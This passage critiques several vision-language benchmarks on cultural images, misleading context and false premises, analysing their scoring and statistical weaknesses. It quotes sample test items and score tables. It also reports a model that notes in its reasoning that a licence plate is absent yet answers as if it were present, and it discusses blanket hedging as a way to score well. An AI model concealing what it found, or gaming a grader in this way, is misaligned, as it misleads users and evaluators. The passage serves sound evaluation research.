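| Qwen2-VL 7B | 8.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 11.8 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 6.8 | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 13.7 | 24% |

Qwen2-VL 2B also gained almost nothing from the right location. It seems to make little use of location text of any kind, which protects it from misleading remarks but also means it ignores useful ones. The larger Qwen models respond to both. GPT-4o lost less than half as many points as GPT-4o mini, so a strong model can resist misleading remarks without ignoring useful ones.

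### Differences between languages

The right location improved accuracy in every language family. Accuracy varied most between languages in the open-ended format, where models did badly in Arabic, Korean, Japanese, Marathi and languages with little training text. The gaps were much smaller with multiple choice. Winata and colleagues infer that the main difficulty may be writing the dish's name rather than recognising the dish.

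That is plausible, but the translated questions vary in quality. The instruction to print only the answer stayed in English, and the mix of scripts among the options depends on how many dishes have a local name on Wikipedia. Some of the released Arabic questions also use an adjective where the grammar needs a country name, asking what "the inhabitants of Chinese" call a dish. A low score in one language can come from these faults as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge.

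### Whether the three conditions are comparable

Winata and colleagues drew dishes and questions at random until they had enough. They did not match the three conditions question by question, so each condition may not include the same dishes.

The overlap in the released questions is still large. The 1,500 different dish-name questions in the large test set cover only 500 dishes and 732 photographs, and each photograph appears in two of the three conditions on average. For example, the same picture of a crêpe appears once without context and once with a mention of France. Teiglach, a Jewish honey pastry, appears in the same two conditions but with a different picture in each.

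The wrong options change even when the picture stays the same. For the crêpe, three of the four are different in the second question. The options are selected at random, so the changes should not systematically favour one condition, but they add noise. Winata and colleagues report only averages, and a flip rate from these data would be hard to interpret because a changed answer on the same photograph may be due to the different options.

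The margin of error is larger than it would be for 15,000 independent questions. A model that recognises egg foo young in French will usually recognise it in Indonesian, so 30 translations of a question are far from 30 independent tests. In the worst case, where a model gets all the translations of a question right or all of them wrong, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for GPT-4o's 6.2-point multiple-choice fall and 3.7 points for its 3.1-point gain. The fall is clear even in that case, but the gain could be due to chance.

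The drop in 16 of 18 models' scores is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models answered the same questions. An unusually hard batch in the misleading condition would have lowered all their scores. The small test set is a useful check because its questions were drawn separately. Scores fell for 16 of 18 models there too, again by 6.2 points for GPT-4o and by 20.8 for NVLM-D.

One of the two exceptions in the small set was Qwen2-VL 2B, which rose from 41.0% without context to 47.1% with misleading context. This rise is most likely noise. The small set has only 100 different questions per condition, so the margin of error could be as large as 14 points, and the same model's score fell by two points on the large set.

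### One instruction that changed the result

The open multilingual model Pangea 7B shows that a fall can come from something other than the location. Winata and colleagues first gave it the same multiple-choice instruction as every other model, which asks for the number of the answer. It often failed to follow this properly. After consulting Pangea's developers, they told it to answer directly with the option letter:

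| Pangea 7B, multiple choice | No context | Helpful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 41.38 | 57.95 | 21.77 |
| Developers' instruction | 52.35 | 63.07 | 49.17 |

With the first instruction, misleading context appeared to lower the model's accuracy by 19.6 points, to near the 20% expected from guessing. With the second, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The restaurants and photographs were the same, so most of the apparent drop came from how the extra text interacted with the instruction.

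Winata and colleagues say that Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL handle varied instructions better, but they publish this kind of comparison only for Pangea. NVLM-D had the largest fall of the 18 models in the main results, so it would be the obvious one to rerun with a different instruction.

### Remarks of very different strength

The misleading prompts also vary in how misleading they are. In a run of 100 released Arabic questions from the large test set, 29 belong to the misleading condition:

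| What the user mentions | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Lunch yesterday at a restaurant of some nationality | 8 |
| A trip to a country to taste "this traditional food" | 7 |
| A friend from a country who gave them the food | 6 |
| A friend who went to a country and sent the picture | 5 |
| A teacher from a country who cooked the food | 2 |
| A restaurant where they ate this food and hated it | 1 |

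Mentioning yesterday's lunch gives a model almost no evidence about today's dish. A question about a trip to Syria to taste "this traditional food" implies that the food is traditional in Syria, but the photograph shows teurgoule, a rice pudding from Normandy. This is more a false premise than an irrelevant remark, and it gives a model that knows little about rice puddings some evidence for the wrong origin. By the odds standard, the two prompts should have quite different effects, but the published scores average them together.

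Some of the prompts are barely misleading. One of the eight prompts about a lunch sets it at an "international" restaurant, which suggests no particular cuisine. In another prompt, a friend who went to the Netherlands sends the user a picture of serabi, an Indonesian pancake, but Indonesian food is common there. Both prompts about a teacher contain an unfilled placeholder where the name of a cuisine should be.

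The helpful and misleading prompts differ in where they name the place as well as in whether the place is right. In the same run of questions, every helpful prompt names the place inside the question, as in "the common name for this dish in Mexico", and every misleading prompt names it in a separate remark beforehand. No prompt mentions lunch at a Chinese restaurant before showing a Chinese dish, or asks what the Japanese call a dish that is not Japanese. There is also no neutral remark, such as one about lunch with a sister, to show how much an extra sentence affects the model whatever its content. The gap between 91.57% and 82.29% for GPT-4o therefore combines the effects of a wrong place and a different kind of prompt.

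Winata and Chersoni (2025), in *Foodies also Need Their Own GPTs*, describe a cleaner pair. A user says they are in Hanoi and about to eat, and sends a picture of either bánh mì, a Vietnamese sandwich, or Hokkien fried rice. The sentence is the same both times, and only its fit with the dish changes. They report that models do better with the typical dish and struggle with the other, but give no separate scores for such pairs. They also treat the errors simply as a weakness, although Vietnamese food is a reasonable guess for an unclear picture from Hanoi.

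### Whether the models followed the location

Winata and colleagues write that models often base their predictions on the wrong location or cuisine. Their scores support the weaker claim that misleading context lowers accuracy. Accuracy and BERTScore do not show which wrong answer a model gave, and the paper does not report how often the wrong answers matched the misleading context.

Many of the multiple-choice questions could not reveal such errors. The wrong options for teurgoule are Filipino, Iranian, Japanese and Indonesian, so a model that relied entirely on the remark about Syria would have no Syrian dish to choose. The eggs Benedict question mentions a Korean restaurant and does include a Korean option, the egg bread *gyeran-ppang*. A useful analysis would compare how often models choose such matching options with and without the remark. An analysis of the open-ended answers would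 be even more informative, because a model can give any answer the cue suggests. Nobody seems to have published either analysis. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) counts errors that match the cue, but its cues are flags and landmarks added to the picture.

Results from WorldCuisines' second task suggest that models may be misled by a wrong location partly because they can name a dish without being able to identify its origin. The task asks where a dish comes from, again with five options, and GPT-4o got 66.5% of these questions right, compared with 88.5% for dish names. A model that can't identify egg foo young as Chinese has less basis for dismissing a Japanese restaurant as irrelevant.

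### Newer models and the unused training questions

Models have since improved at both tasks. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* reports that GPT-5 scored 92.7% on multiple-choice questions about dish names and 78.4% on those about locations. It compares the dish-name score with the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored without context, but does not break down GPT-5's results by condition. The improvement therefore does not show whether GPT-5 is any harder to mislead.

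In 2026, models are still much better at recognising a dish than at knowing its origin. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pictures of food and cooking. Models that scored above 94% on standard four-option questions reached at most 56% when they had to assign dishes to Chinese regional cuisines, also with four options. They scored 7 to 18 points higher on this regional task when given only the dish's name instead of the picture. This suggests that such a model would have trouble noticing when a user named the wrong Chinese region, even for a dish it recognised, but the study did not test misleading remarks.

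The questions are still used. *M4-RAG* (2025), for example, uses all 60,000 questions in the large test set to study models that look up documents before they answer. Winata and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard, but nobody seems to have published separate scores in the three conditions for any model from 2025 or 2026.

The training set has attracted even less attention. It contains 271,770 questions with misleading context, about as many as with helpful context or none, and its dishes and question wordings do not overlap with those of the test sets. Winata and colleagues offer it for improving models, but no published model appears to have been trained on the misleading questions. If those questions follow the same pattern as the Arabic ones, a place named inside the question would always be right and a place named in a remark would nearly always be wrong. A model could then score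 well by ignoring every remark without checking it against the picture, and it would also ignore users who correctly mention the restaurant their dish came from. Adding true remarks about restaurants, friends and trips to the training questions would remove that shortcut.

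## Questions that assume something false about the image

Some of WorldCuisines' misleading prompts nearly state a falsehood, like the one implying that a Norman rice pudding is traditional in Syria. IndicVisionBench goes further by including a question with a false premise for every image. Faraz and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

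### How a model drafts the false premise

The English question set covers 4,011 images of Indian food, festivals, clothing, monuments and other subjects. Volunteers took some of the photographs, and cultural experts collected the rest from the web, aiming for about 100 per state or territory. Annotators gave each image a few keywords, which a VLM expanded into a caption. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash then drafted six questions per image, with reference answers, and human reviewers corrected them. Each image has two short-answer questions, one long-answer question, one multiple-choice question, one true-or-false question and one false-premise question.

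Faraz and colleagues used a separate prompt for the false-premise question. It asks Gemini for a confident question whose assumption is wrong but close to the truth, and it rules out yes-or-no questions and any hint that the question assumes something. Two of the examples in the prompt are:

- "Which Sikh gurdwara is being shown here?", for a picture of a Hindu temple (a gurdwara is a Sikh place of worship);
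- "What are the main ingredients in this chicken tandoori dish?", for a picture of paneer tikka, which is made of cheese.

Some of these premises are easier to reject than others. A temple often has statues of gods, which a gurdwara would not have, but chicken and paneer can look alike under the same red marinade. A picture of either dish may therefore justify only doubt about the premise, and the scoring accepts doubt.

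### Ten points for each answer

The tested model receives the image, the question and an instruction to answer in detail. Nothing warns it that the premise may be false. GPT-4o then compares its answer with the reference answer and awards points in two parts:

- **The premise:** 5 points if the answer says that the assumption is wrong or that the model can't confirm it, and 0 if the answer goes along with it.
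- **The image:** 0 to 5 points for identifying what the picture really shows.

To get full marks on the tandoori question, a model has to say that the dish isn't chicken and identify it as paneer tikka. It doesn't have to list any ingredients, so the score doesn't measure whether the model went on to help the user.

The average score also limits how often a model can have questioned the premise. Every answer that did so earned at least 5 points, so the share of such answers can't exceed the average divided by 5. The last column of this table applies that rule to the English results:

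| Model | First short answer | Long answer | False premise | Premises questioned, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 9.30 | 5.79 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 8.75 | 2.95 | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.98 | 8.55 | 2.62 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.68 | 8.56 | 1.50 | 30% |
| Pangea 7B | 6.72 | 7.01 | 0.67 | 13% |
| PALO 7B | 5.51 | 7.12 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Maya | 5.00 | 6.98 | 0.16 | 3% |
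| Chitrarth-1 | 6.22 | 7.53 | 0.03 | under 1% |

Chitrarth-1, a small model built for Indian languages, questioned the false premise for at most 24 of the 4,011 images, though it did reasonably well on the long-answer questions. Both types of question came with the same instruction to answer in detail, so a lack of room for a correction does not explain the low scores on the false-premise questions.

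The four larger models also answered 88% to 95% of the true-or-false questions correctly. In this format, which *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) uses to test false cultural statements, the model judges whether a claim is true rather than answering a question that assumes it is.

### Ten Indian languages

For 1,007 images, Faraz and colleagues translated the questions into the main language of the region shown. On false premises, the small models scored below 0.2 in every Indian language they were tested in, so this table shows only the four larger ones:

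| Model | English | Lowest Indian language | Highest Indian language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 2.73 (Telugu) | 5.71 (Punjabi) |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 0.67 (Kannada) | 4.00 (Punjabi) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.50 | 0.68 (Marathi) | 2.94 (Punjabi) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.62 | 0.07 (Telugu) | 1.18 (Hindi) |

Three of the four models did best in Punjabi, but this is weak evidence about the language itself. Each language has its own images, and the published multiple-choice accuracies are consistent with a Punjabi set of 31 images, compared with 448 for Hindi. With so few images, Gemini's Punjabi score could be off by as much as 1.7 points.

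A separate set of 106 images has the same questions in all 11 languages, which allows a fairer comparison. On that set, Gemini scored 6.14 on false premises in English, 5.53 in Hindi and 4.09 in Odia, with the other languages in between. The language of the question therefore makes some difference even when the images stay the same.

On the 106 images, GPT-4o scored only 1.10 on the English false-premise questions, compared with 2.95 on the main set, even though its multiple-choice accuracy was 90% on both. Llama 4 and Gemma 3 scored higher than on the main set, which put GPT-4o in fourth place instead of second. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the margin of error for 106 images is at most about 0.9 points. Faraz and colleagues do not explain it either, so GPT-4o's second place in the main table is doubtful.

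### A model that doubted everything would score 5

A model that replied to every false-premise question with "I can't confirm that from this picture" would earn 5 points each time and beat every model in the table except Gemini. IndicVisionBench has no matching questions with true premises, so it does not penalise needless doubt. A high score can therefore come from knowing the subject or from a habit of hedging. The scores near zero are easier to interpret, because those models almost never expressed doubt.

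Faraz and colleagues did test how much the picture contributes to the other open-ended questions. They removed it for the set of 106 images and asked three models the same questions again. These are the English results:

| Model | Short answer, with image | Short answer, without | Long answer, with image | Long answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.22 | 4.14 | 9.45 | 6.58 |
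| Gemma 3 27B | 6.98 | 3.25 | 8.70 | 6.43 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 5.95 | 4.18 | 7.49 | 6.37 |

The image clearly helps, but a model can score more than 6 points for a long answer without it. Part of each score in the main table therefore reflects general knowledge and plausible writing.

The published test leaves out the false-premise questions. On those questions, a model that pointed out that the picture was missing would get 5 points for not confirming the premise, so GPT-4o might well score higher without the image than with it.

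### A different question as the baseline

GPT-4o scores 8.19 on short-answer questions and 2.95 on false-premise questions, but this drop does not isolate the effect of the false premise. The two types of question ask for different facts about the image, and GPT-4o, which is also the grader, scores them by different rules. A short answer gets credit for resembling the reference answer, while an answer to a false-premise question usually has to challenge the user to get any points.

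A matched pair of questions would ask "Which temple is this?" and "Which gurdwara is this?" about the same photograph of a temple. Researchers could then count how often a model names the temple when asked the first question but accepts that the building is a gurdwara when asked the second. If they ask only the second question, a low score can also mean that the model never recognised the temple.

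The scores are also in doubt because two of the tested models helped to write or grade the test. GPT-4o grades its own answers, and Faraz and colleagues publish no comparison of its grades with human ones. A bias in its own favour could explain its small lead over Llama 4, but not why its score is so low. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to write the questions and reference answers, so if the reviewers missed one of its mistakes, it could get credit for repeating it. Gemini's lead of almost three points is probably too large to come from this alone, but its true size is uncertain.

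### Biblical scenes in German schoolbooks

*VLM@school* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025), which came out five months before IndicVisionBench, also includes misleading questions about pictures that require cultural knowledge. It has 2,038 German questions about 486 images, at the level of school years eight to ten, and was used to test 13 open models in nine subjects, including religion. Some questions refer to things that would fit the picture but are absent from it, such as an angel's harp in a painting of the Annunciation.

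Gemma 3 27B scored highest on religion overall (52.9%) but got only 7 of the 24 misleading religion questions right (29.2%). Mistral Small 3.1 scored 48.8% on religion overall and got 4 of the misleading questions right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 9 right according to the paper's text but 4 according to its table. The table probably contains a copying error, because its rows for the 72B and 32B models are identical. With only 24 questions, Gemma's result has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is too large to rank the models by these scores.

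Questions with false premises were not harder in every subject. Mistral Small 3.1 answered 64.7% of the misleading biology questions correctly, compared with 46.6% of all biology questions, and it also did slightly better on the misleading history questions. The gap between false-premise questions and others therefore depends partly on which questions are in each set. This is also a reason to be cautious about IndicVisionBench.

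The replies to one question show two kinds of error. The painting illustrates the Gospel story in which a crowd wants to stone a woman for adultery and Jesus intervenes. Peinl and Tischler asked why the women were throwing stones at the man in the middle, though no women in the picture are doing so. Mistral correctly said that the woman had been caught in adultery, but invented a motive for the stone-throwers, saying they believed that Jesus was going to condemn her. Qwen retold the Bible story and said nothing false, but it never mentioned that the question was wrong. A pupil who reads its answer could still believe that the women were attacking Jesus.

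Other questions suggest that a model can recognise a scene without using what it knows about it. Qwen identified a picture of the creation of Adam and Eve, but when asked what the woman was made of, it answered that she came from the man's arm. When Peinl and Tischler first asked it to name the scene and kept its answer in the conversation, it answered the second question correctly. They therefore expected models to do much better if the models stated their observations before answering. Later evidence suggests the opposite for questions with false premises.

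### Reasoning that notices the error and carries on

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested false premises with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used 258 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, so its results concern general rather than culturally specific images. The idea came from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people asked about an object that was never there become more likely to report having seen it.

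For each photograph, the model Qwen3.5-Plus named an object in the picture and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Wang, Cui and colleagues then asked four questions. These are the average results for ten models without reasoning, with a canoe as an invented example of an unrelated object:

| Question | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.2% |
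| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 76.0% |
| Is the canoe in the upper or the lower half? | There is no canoe | 71.9% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 45.2% |

This design allows comparisons on the same image, which IndicVisionBench does not. Accuracy fell by 31 points when the question assumed the magazine was there instead of asking whether it was. It fell by 27 points when the question named an object resembling something in the picture instead of an unrelated one. False premises therefore mislead models most when they are nearly right, as Faraz and colleagues designed theirs to be.

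Reasoning made little difference to the direct question about the magazine, or improved the answers, but it made the false-premise results worse for all five models tested in both modes:

| Model | Is it there? Without reasoning | Is it there? With reasoning | Where is it? Without reasoning | Where is it? With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% | 78.3% | 74.8% | 36.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6% | 83.0% | 68.6% | 52.3% |
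| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5% | 77.9% | 45.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 84.1% | 58.1% | 40.3% |

The two Qwen3-VL models are separately released versions, so differences in training may also contribute to the difference in their results. But in more than two thirds of the reasoning models' false-premise errors, the model answered as if an object were present even though it had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly.

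The written reasoning shows how this can happen. Asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the picture contained no licence plate. It then concluded that it had to answer anyway, considered which of two other signs the user might mean, and replied that the plate was on the right. In the newspaper example, it first described the object as a newspaper or a large magazine, then ignored the difference and placed "the magazine" in the lower half. Letting the Seed models reason more did not reliably help.

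The licence plate error is more serious than the newspaper error. A user who calls a newspaper a magazine still learns where it is, and a friend might also answer without correcting the word. The licence plate answer sends the user to look for something that doesn't exist and hides that the model had found nothing there.

Some replies only partly corrected the false premise. Seed-2.0-Lite often said that the object was absent, but then described the position of something else or where the object would have been. When Wang, Cui and colleagues replaced their judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, with the stricter GPT-5.4 mini, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the hardest question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. Few other scores changed much. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain its lead. However, Qwen3.5-Plus had also chosen the object pairs, and changing the judge can't remove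 that advantage.

### Repeating the false description

A user who gets no correction may keep using the wrong name. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FPCO-Dialog* with ten-question conversations about 1,080 general photographs from COCO and Open Images. The first three questions describe an object correctly. The other seven repeat one false description of the object's identity (calling a train a bus), one of its attributes (calling a green train red) or its location.

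Two judge models decided whether each reply corrected the description. Using the right word was enough, and a reply could correct the user and answer the question too. The judges agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 360 replies. These are the results for six of the 20 models, averaged over the seven false questions:

| Model | Wrong identity corrected | Wrong location corrected | All three types corrected |
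|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96% | 31% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 23% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 1% | 8% |

On the opening questions, where the description was right, the 20 models objected only about 1% of the time, so the models with high rates were not contradicting everything. IndicVisionBench would need a similar set of questions with true premises to rule out the possibility that models object whether or not the premise is true.

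GPT-5 corrected the user far less often than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 fell in between. Terse answers may explain part of the difference. Asked which way a "sedan" was facing when the picture showed a pickup truck, GPT-5.4 answered only "Toward the left." A token limit may also have lowered GPT-5's correction rate. Ma and colleagues allowed it as few as 512 tokens per reply, including its hidden reasoning, and an answer cut short would count as a failure to correct.

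Some models corrected false descriptions less often when the descriptions were repeated. GPT-5.4 corrected 37% of them the first time they appeared and 27% the seventh time. The correction rate fell by more than five percentage points for ten of the 20 models, but stayed at about 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The drop is not necessarily a fault if a model has already corrected the user, since people rarely repeat a correction in every sentence. It is worse if the model missed the error at first, because each further answer then confirms the user's mistake.

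Ma and colleagues do not treat every missing correction as an error, because a listener may go along with a harmless false assumption. For example, the truck faces left whether the user calls it a sedan or a pickup. A wrong location is often also harmless when the user asks about an object's colour, which may be why models corrected only 15% of wrong locations on average. In the IndicVisionBench examples, however, the answer depends on the false assumption, so a model that lists the ingredients of a chicken dish or names a gurdwara gives the user wrong information about the picture.

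GPT-4o questioned at most 59% of the false premises about Indian images, but it scored 85% on wrong identities, so it evidently can contradict a user who calls a train a bus. However, Ma and colleagues chose clearly incompatible names, while Faraz and colleagues asked for assumptions close to the truth. The newspaper and magazine questions show that closeness alone can cause many errors, even with familiar objects. To measure how much cultural unfamiliarity adds, researchers would need equally close false premises about everyday and regional subjects.

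## False statements that fit the culture but not the picture

A false-premise question hides its error in an assumption. Researchers can also state the error openly and ask the model whether it is true. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Basel Mousi and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute did this with photographs from the Middle East and North Africa. One of them shows a weapon, and the model has to judge three statements about it:

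- It is a traditional khanjar (a curved dagger from Oman and its neighbours).
- It is a ceremonial sword used in traditional dances.
- It is a hunting knife designed for outdoor survival.

The khanjar statement is true. The other two are *counterfactual statements*, which sound plausible for the region but contradict the picture. The model gets each statement in a separate prompt.

A model that accepts two of the three mutually exclusive statements has made a mistake, however unclear the picture is. Guessing that a dish is chawanmushi after a remark about a Japanese restaurant can be reasonable, but a weapon can't be both a khanjar and a hunting knife. The probabilities of such statements add up to at most 100%, so at most one can be more likely true than false.

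### How the statements were chosen

Mousi and colleagues released their test set, M2CQA, in February 2026. It has 9,990 images from 17 countries, each with one true statement and two counterfactual ones. Every statement exists in English, Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written language), Egyptian Arabic and Levantine Arabic, which people speak in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The team found the images through web searches and produced the statements in four steps:

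1. GPT-4.1 wrote a question about each image, with three answer options.
2. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer the question without the image. If both succeeded, the team dropped it.
3. Machine translation put the remaining questions into the three kinds of Arabic.
4. GPT-4.1 turned each answer option into a statement.

The filter in the second step removes questions that a model could answer from the wording or general knowledge. It also makes the set harder than an ordinary collection of photographs from the region, because it keeps only pictures where the obvious guess is wrong. The khanjar question passed the filter, so at least one of the two models must have guessed another weapon.

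Some of the counterfactual statements are more plausible than others. For a picture of an abaya, a loose robe, the statements describe the garment as a kimono or a sari. For a picture of Al Bayt Stadium in Qatar, they name two other Qatari stadiums. M2CQA has no comparison set of obviously implausible statements or of pictures from more familiar cultures, so it can't show how much of a model's error rate comes from cultural plausibility or from unfamiliar subjects.

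### The counterfactual hallucination rate

A model's acceptance of a true statement is weak evidence that it used the picture. Mousi and colleagues illustrate this with two photographs of lanterns, one in a street decorated for Ramadan and the other among snow and Christmas baubles. A model that links every lantern with Ramadan will be right about the first photograph, but it will also wrongly link the second to Ramadan.

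They therefore count how often a model accepts the true statement and then accepts a false one as well. Let T be the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and B the share for which it judges all three statements correctly. Every image in B is also in T, so T − B is the share for which the model accepted the truth and at least one counterfactual statement. Dividing by T gives the *counterfactual hallucination rate* ("hallucination" is the field's word for output that the image does not support):

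counterfactual hallucination rate = (T − B) / T

Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 900 of 1,000 images and rejects both false ones for 720 of those. The rate is (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 0.20. Like the flip rate, it is the share of initial successes that fail a further test, which here is a different statement about the same picture.

The other 100 images have no effect on the rate. If the model rejects "khanjar" and accepts "hunting knife", it has misidentified the weapon, but it has not contradicted itself and the rate ignores the error. A low rate can therefore go with poor knowledge, as these imaginary models that never look at the picture show:

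| Model's behaviour | True statements accepted | All three right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tosses a coin for each statement | 50% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| Answers "true" to a random 5% of statements | 5% | 4.5% | 0.10 |
| Always answers "false" | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The model that rejects 95% of statements, whether true or false, matches the study's best English result for plain true-or-false answers. Mousi and colleagues warn against interpreting the rate without also considering the share of true statements a model accepts.

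A 2026 competition called ImageEval used the same measure on similar Arab images, but its rules stated that exactly one of the three statements was true. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Pasa, Najjar and colleagues, 2026) reports that every system on the leaderboards scored 0 on this measure. A system that picks one statement automatically rejects the other two, so it can't contradict itself. The paper's own system still picked the wrong statement for 51 of 1,000 images in English and 96 in Modern Standard Arabic, while the best teams were wrong on 29 and 36, respectively.

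Pasa and colleagues also measured how strongly their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, preferred "true" to "false" for each statement separately. For a plate of rice and meat, the model favored "true" by about 170 to 1 for "Middle Eastern cuisine", the right answer, and by about 100 to 1 for "Indian cuisine". It would accept both statements if asked about each separately, but it chose correctly when it saw all the statements together.

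This pattern seems to be common. On 500 English development questions, the team scored each statement separately and chose the one with the highest odds. This method was right 94.4% of the time. A high counterfactual hallucination rate can therefore come from setting the threshold for "true" too low, even when the model ranks the right statement first.

### English, Standard Arabic and dialect

Mousi and colleagues tested only open models from 2025. Two of the four in their main comparison, Fanar-Oryx and AIN, are versions of Qwen models with further training in Arabic language and culture. These are the results when the model answers only "true" or "false", with Egyptian and Levantine averaged as "dialects". The last column is calculated from the published figures by multiplying the share of true statements accepted by one minus the rate:

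| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Rate | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | English | 93% | 94% | 0.10 | 84% |
| | Standard Arabic | 88% | 91% | 0.14 | 76% |
| | Dialects | 88% | 90% | 0.17 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 94% | 88% | 0.19 | 76% |
| | Standard Arabic | 93% | 81% | 0.30 | 65% |
| | Dialects | 93% | 79% | 0.32 | 63% |
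| Fanar-Oryx | English | 94% | 93% | 0.12 | 83% |
| | Standard Arabic | 74% | 92% | 0.14 | 64% |
| | Dialects | 71% | 92% | 0.15 | 60% |
| AIN | English | 93% | 91% | 0.14 | 80% |
| | Standard Arabic | 95% | 60% | 0.55 | 43% |
| | Dialects | 97% | 38% | 0.79 | 20% |

The pictures are the same in every language, so they can't explain the differences. AIN answered "true" to most dialect statements, including 62% of the false ones. Training on Arabic material evidently did not teach it to check an Arabic statement against the picture. Supplying a definition can also make models say "yes" more often.

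In the dialects, Fanar-Oryx had a slightly lower rate than Qwen3-VL-32B, at 0.15 against 0.17, but it rejected 29% of the true statements and got all three statements right for far fewer images. Gemma 3 got all three right for slightly more images than Fanar-Oryx, although its rate was twice as high.

Mousi and colleagues describe a rise from English to Standard Arabic and a further rise in the dialects, but the second rise is only 0.01 to 0.03 for three of the four models. Larger models generally had lower rates, especially in Arabic, though Gemma 3 improved little beyond its middle size.

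Even without a picture, models make more unsupported claims in less-used languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models on a text-only task in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. They found consistently higher rates of unsupported claims in the languages with less training text, particularly Icelandic. Some of the effect in M2CQA may therefore come from weaker language skills and have little to do with vision or culture.

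The language gap persists when a model has to choose one statement. Pasa and colleagues' system was right only in English on 52 images and only in Standard Arabic on seven. They attribute the difference mainly to tuning their method on English questions. Another team's scores in the two languages differed by 0.6 points, so a system can nearly close the gap in this format.

### When the translation changes the statement

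Some of the gap comes from the translations. For example, Pasa and colleagues' system got an image of a ritual washing of feet wrong only in Arabic. The translation had turned the true statement into "strange religious rituals", and the system chose "baptism" instead.

One of M2CQA's published examples has a similar fault. The English statement says that a tall minaret is the most prominent feature of a mosque, and the answer key marks it false. The Levantine version says only that the mosque in the picture has a tall minaret. The key marks this false too, although it would be true of any mosque with a tall minaret, whether or not the minaret is prominent. A model that read the Levantine sentence correctly and accepted it could be counted as hallucinating.

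Arabic speakers rated 100 translated questions in each variety of Arabic on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.66 for Standard Arabic, 4.41 for Egyptian and 4.36 for Levantine, which suggests that most translations were good, though between 6% and 13% of the questions scored below 4, depending on the variety. The raters did not see the statements that GPT-4.1 later made from the questions.

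The comparison between Standard Arabic and the dialects has a further weakness, because Qatar's Fanar translation system produced the Standard Arabic and GPT-4.1 produced the dialects. This difference alone could explain the small rises of 0.01 to 0.03.

### Answering before or after reasoning

Mousi and colleagues also varied the instruction. One version asked only for "true" or "false", another for the answer followed by evidence, and a third for reasoning steps followed by the answer. These are the results in the dialects:

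| Model | Rate: answer only | Rate: answer, then evidence | Rate: reasoning, then answer | All three right, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 73%, 73%, 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 63%, 64%, 69% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 60%, 53%, 46% |
| AIN | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 20%, 52%, 24% |

Asking for evidence after the answer lowered the rate for every model here, most of all for AIN. Mousi and colleagues suggest that having to justify an answer makes a model rely more on the image. But the model writes "true" or "false" before it writes any evidence, so only the instruction to give evidence can have changed the answer.

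That instruction helped AIN, raising the share of images with all three statements right from 20% to 52%. The share did not change for Qwen3-VL-32B, because it accepted fewer false statements but also fewer true ones. The same happened in English and Standard Arabic. Fanar-Oryx rejected so many more true statements that it did worse overall, even though its rate improved.

The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which says that reasoning before answering "consistently increases" hallucination. Reasoning first raised the hallucination rate in seven of the twelve combinations of model and language, compared with giving only an answer. It lowered the rate for Gemma 3 in all three languages and for AIN in the dialects, and left Qwen3-VL-32B's dialect rate unchanged.

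One of these comparisons uses doubtful numbers. The paper's significance tests imply a rate of about 0.61 for Fanar-Oryx in Standard Arabic with the answer-only prompt, while the main results give 0.14. The lower figure is more credible because the model rejects 92% of false statements, so its rate can't be as high as 0.61.

### The star anise in the biryani

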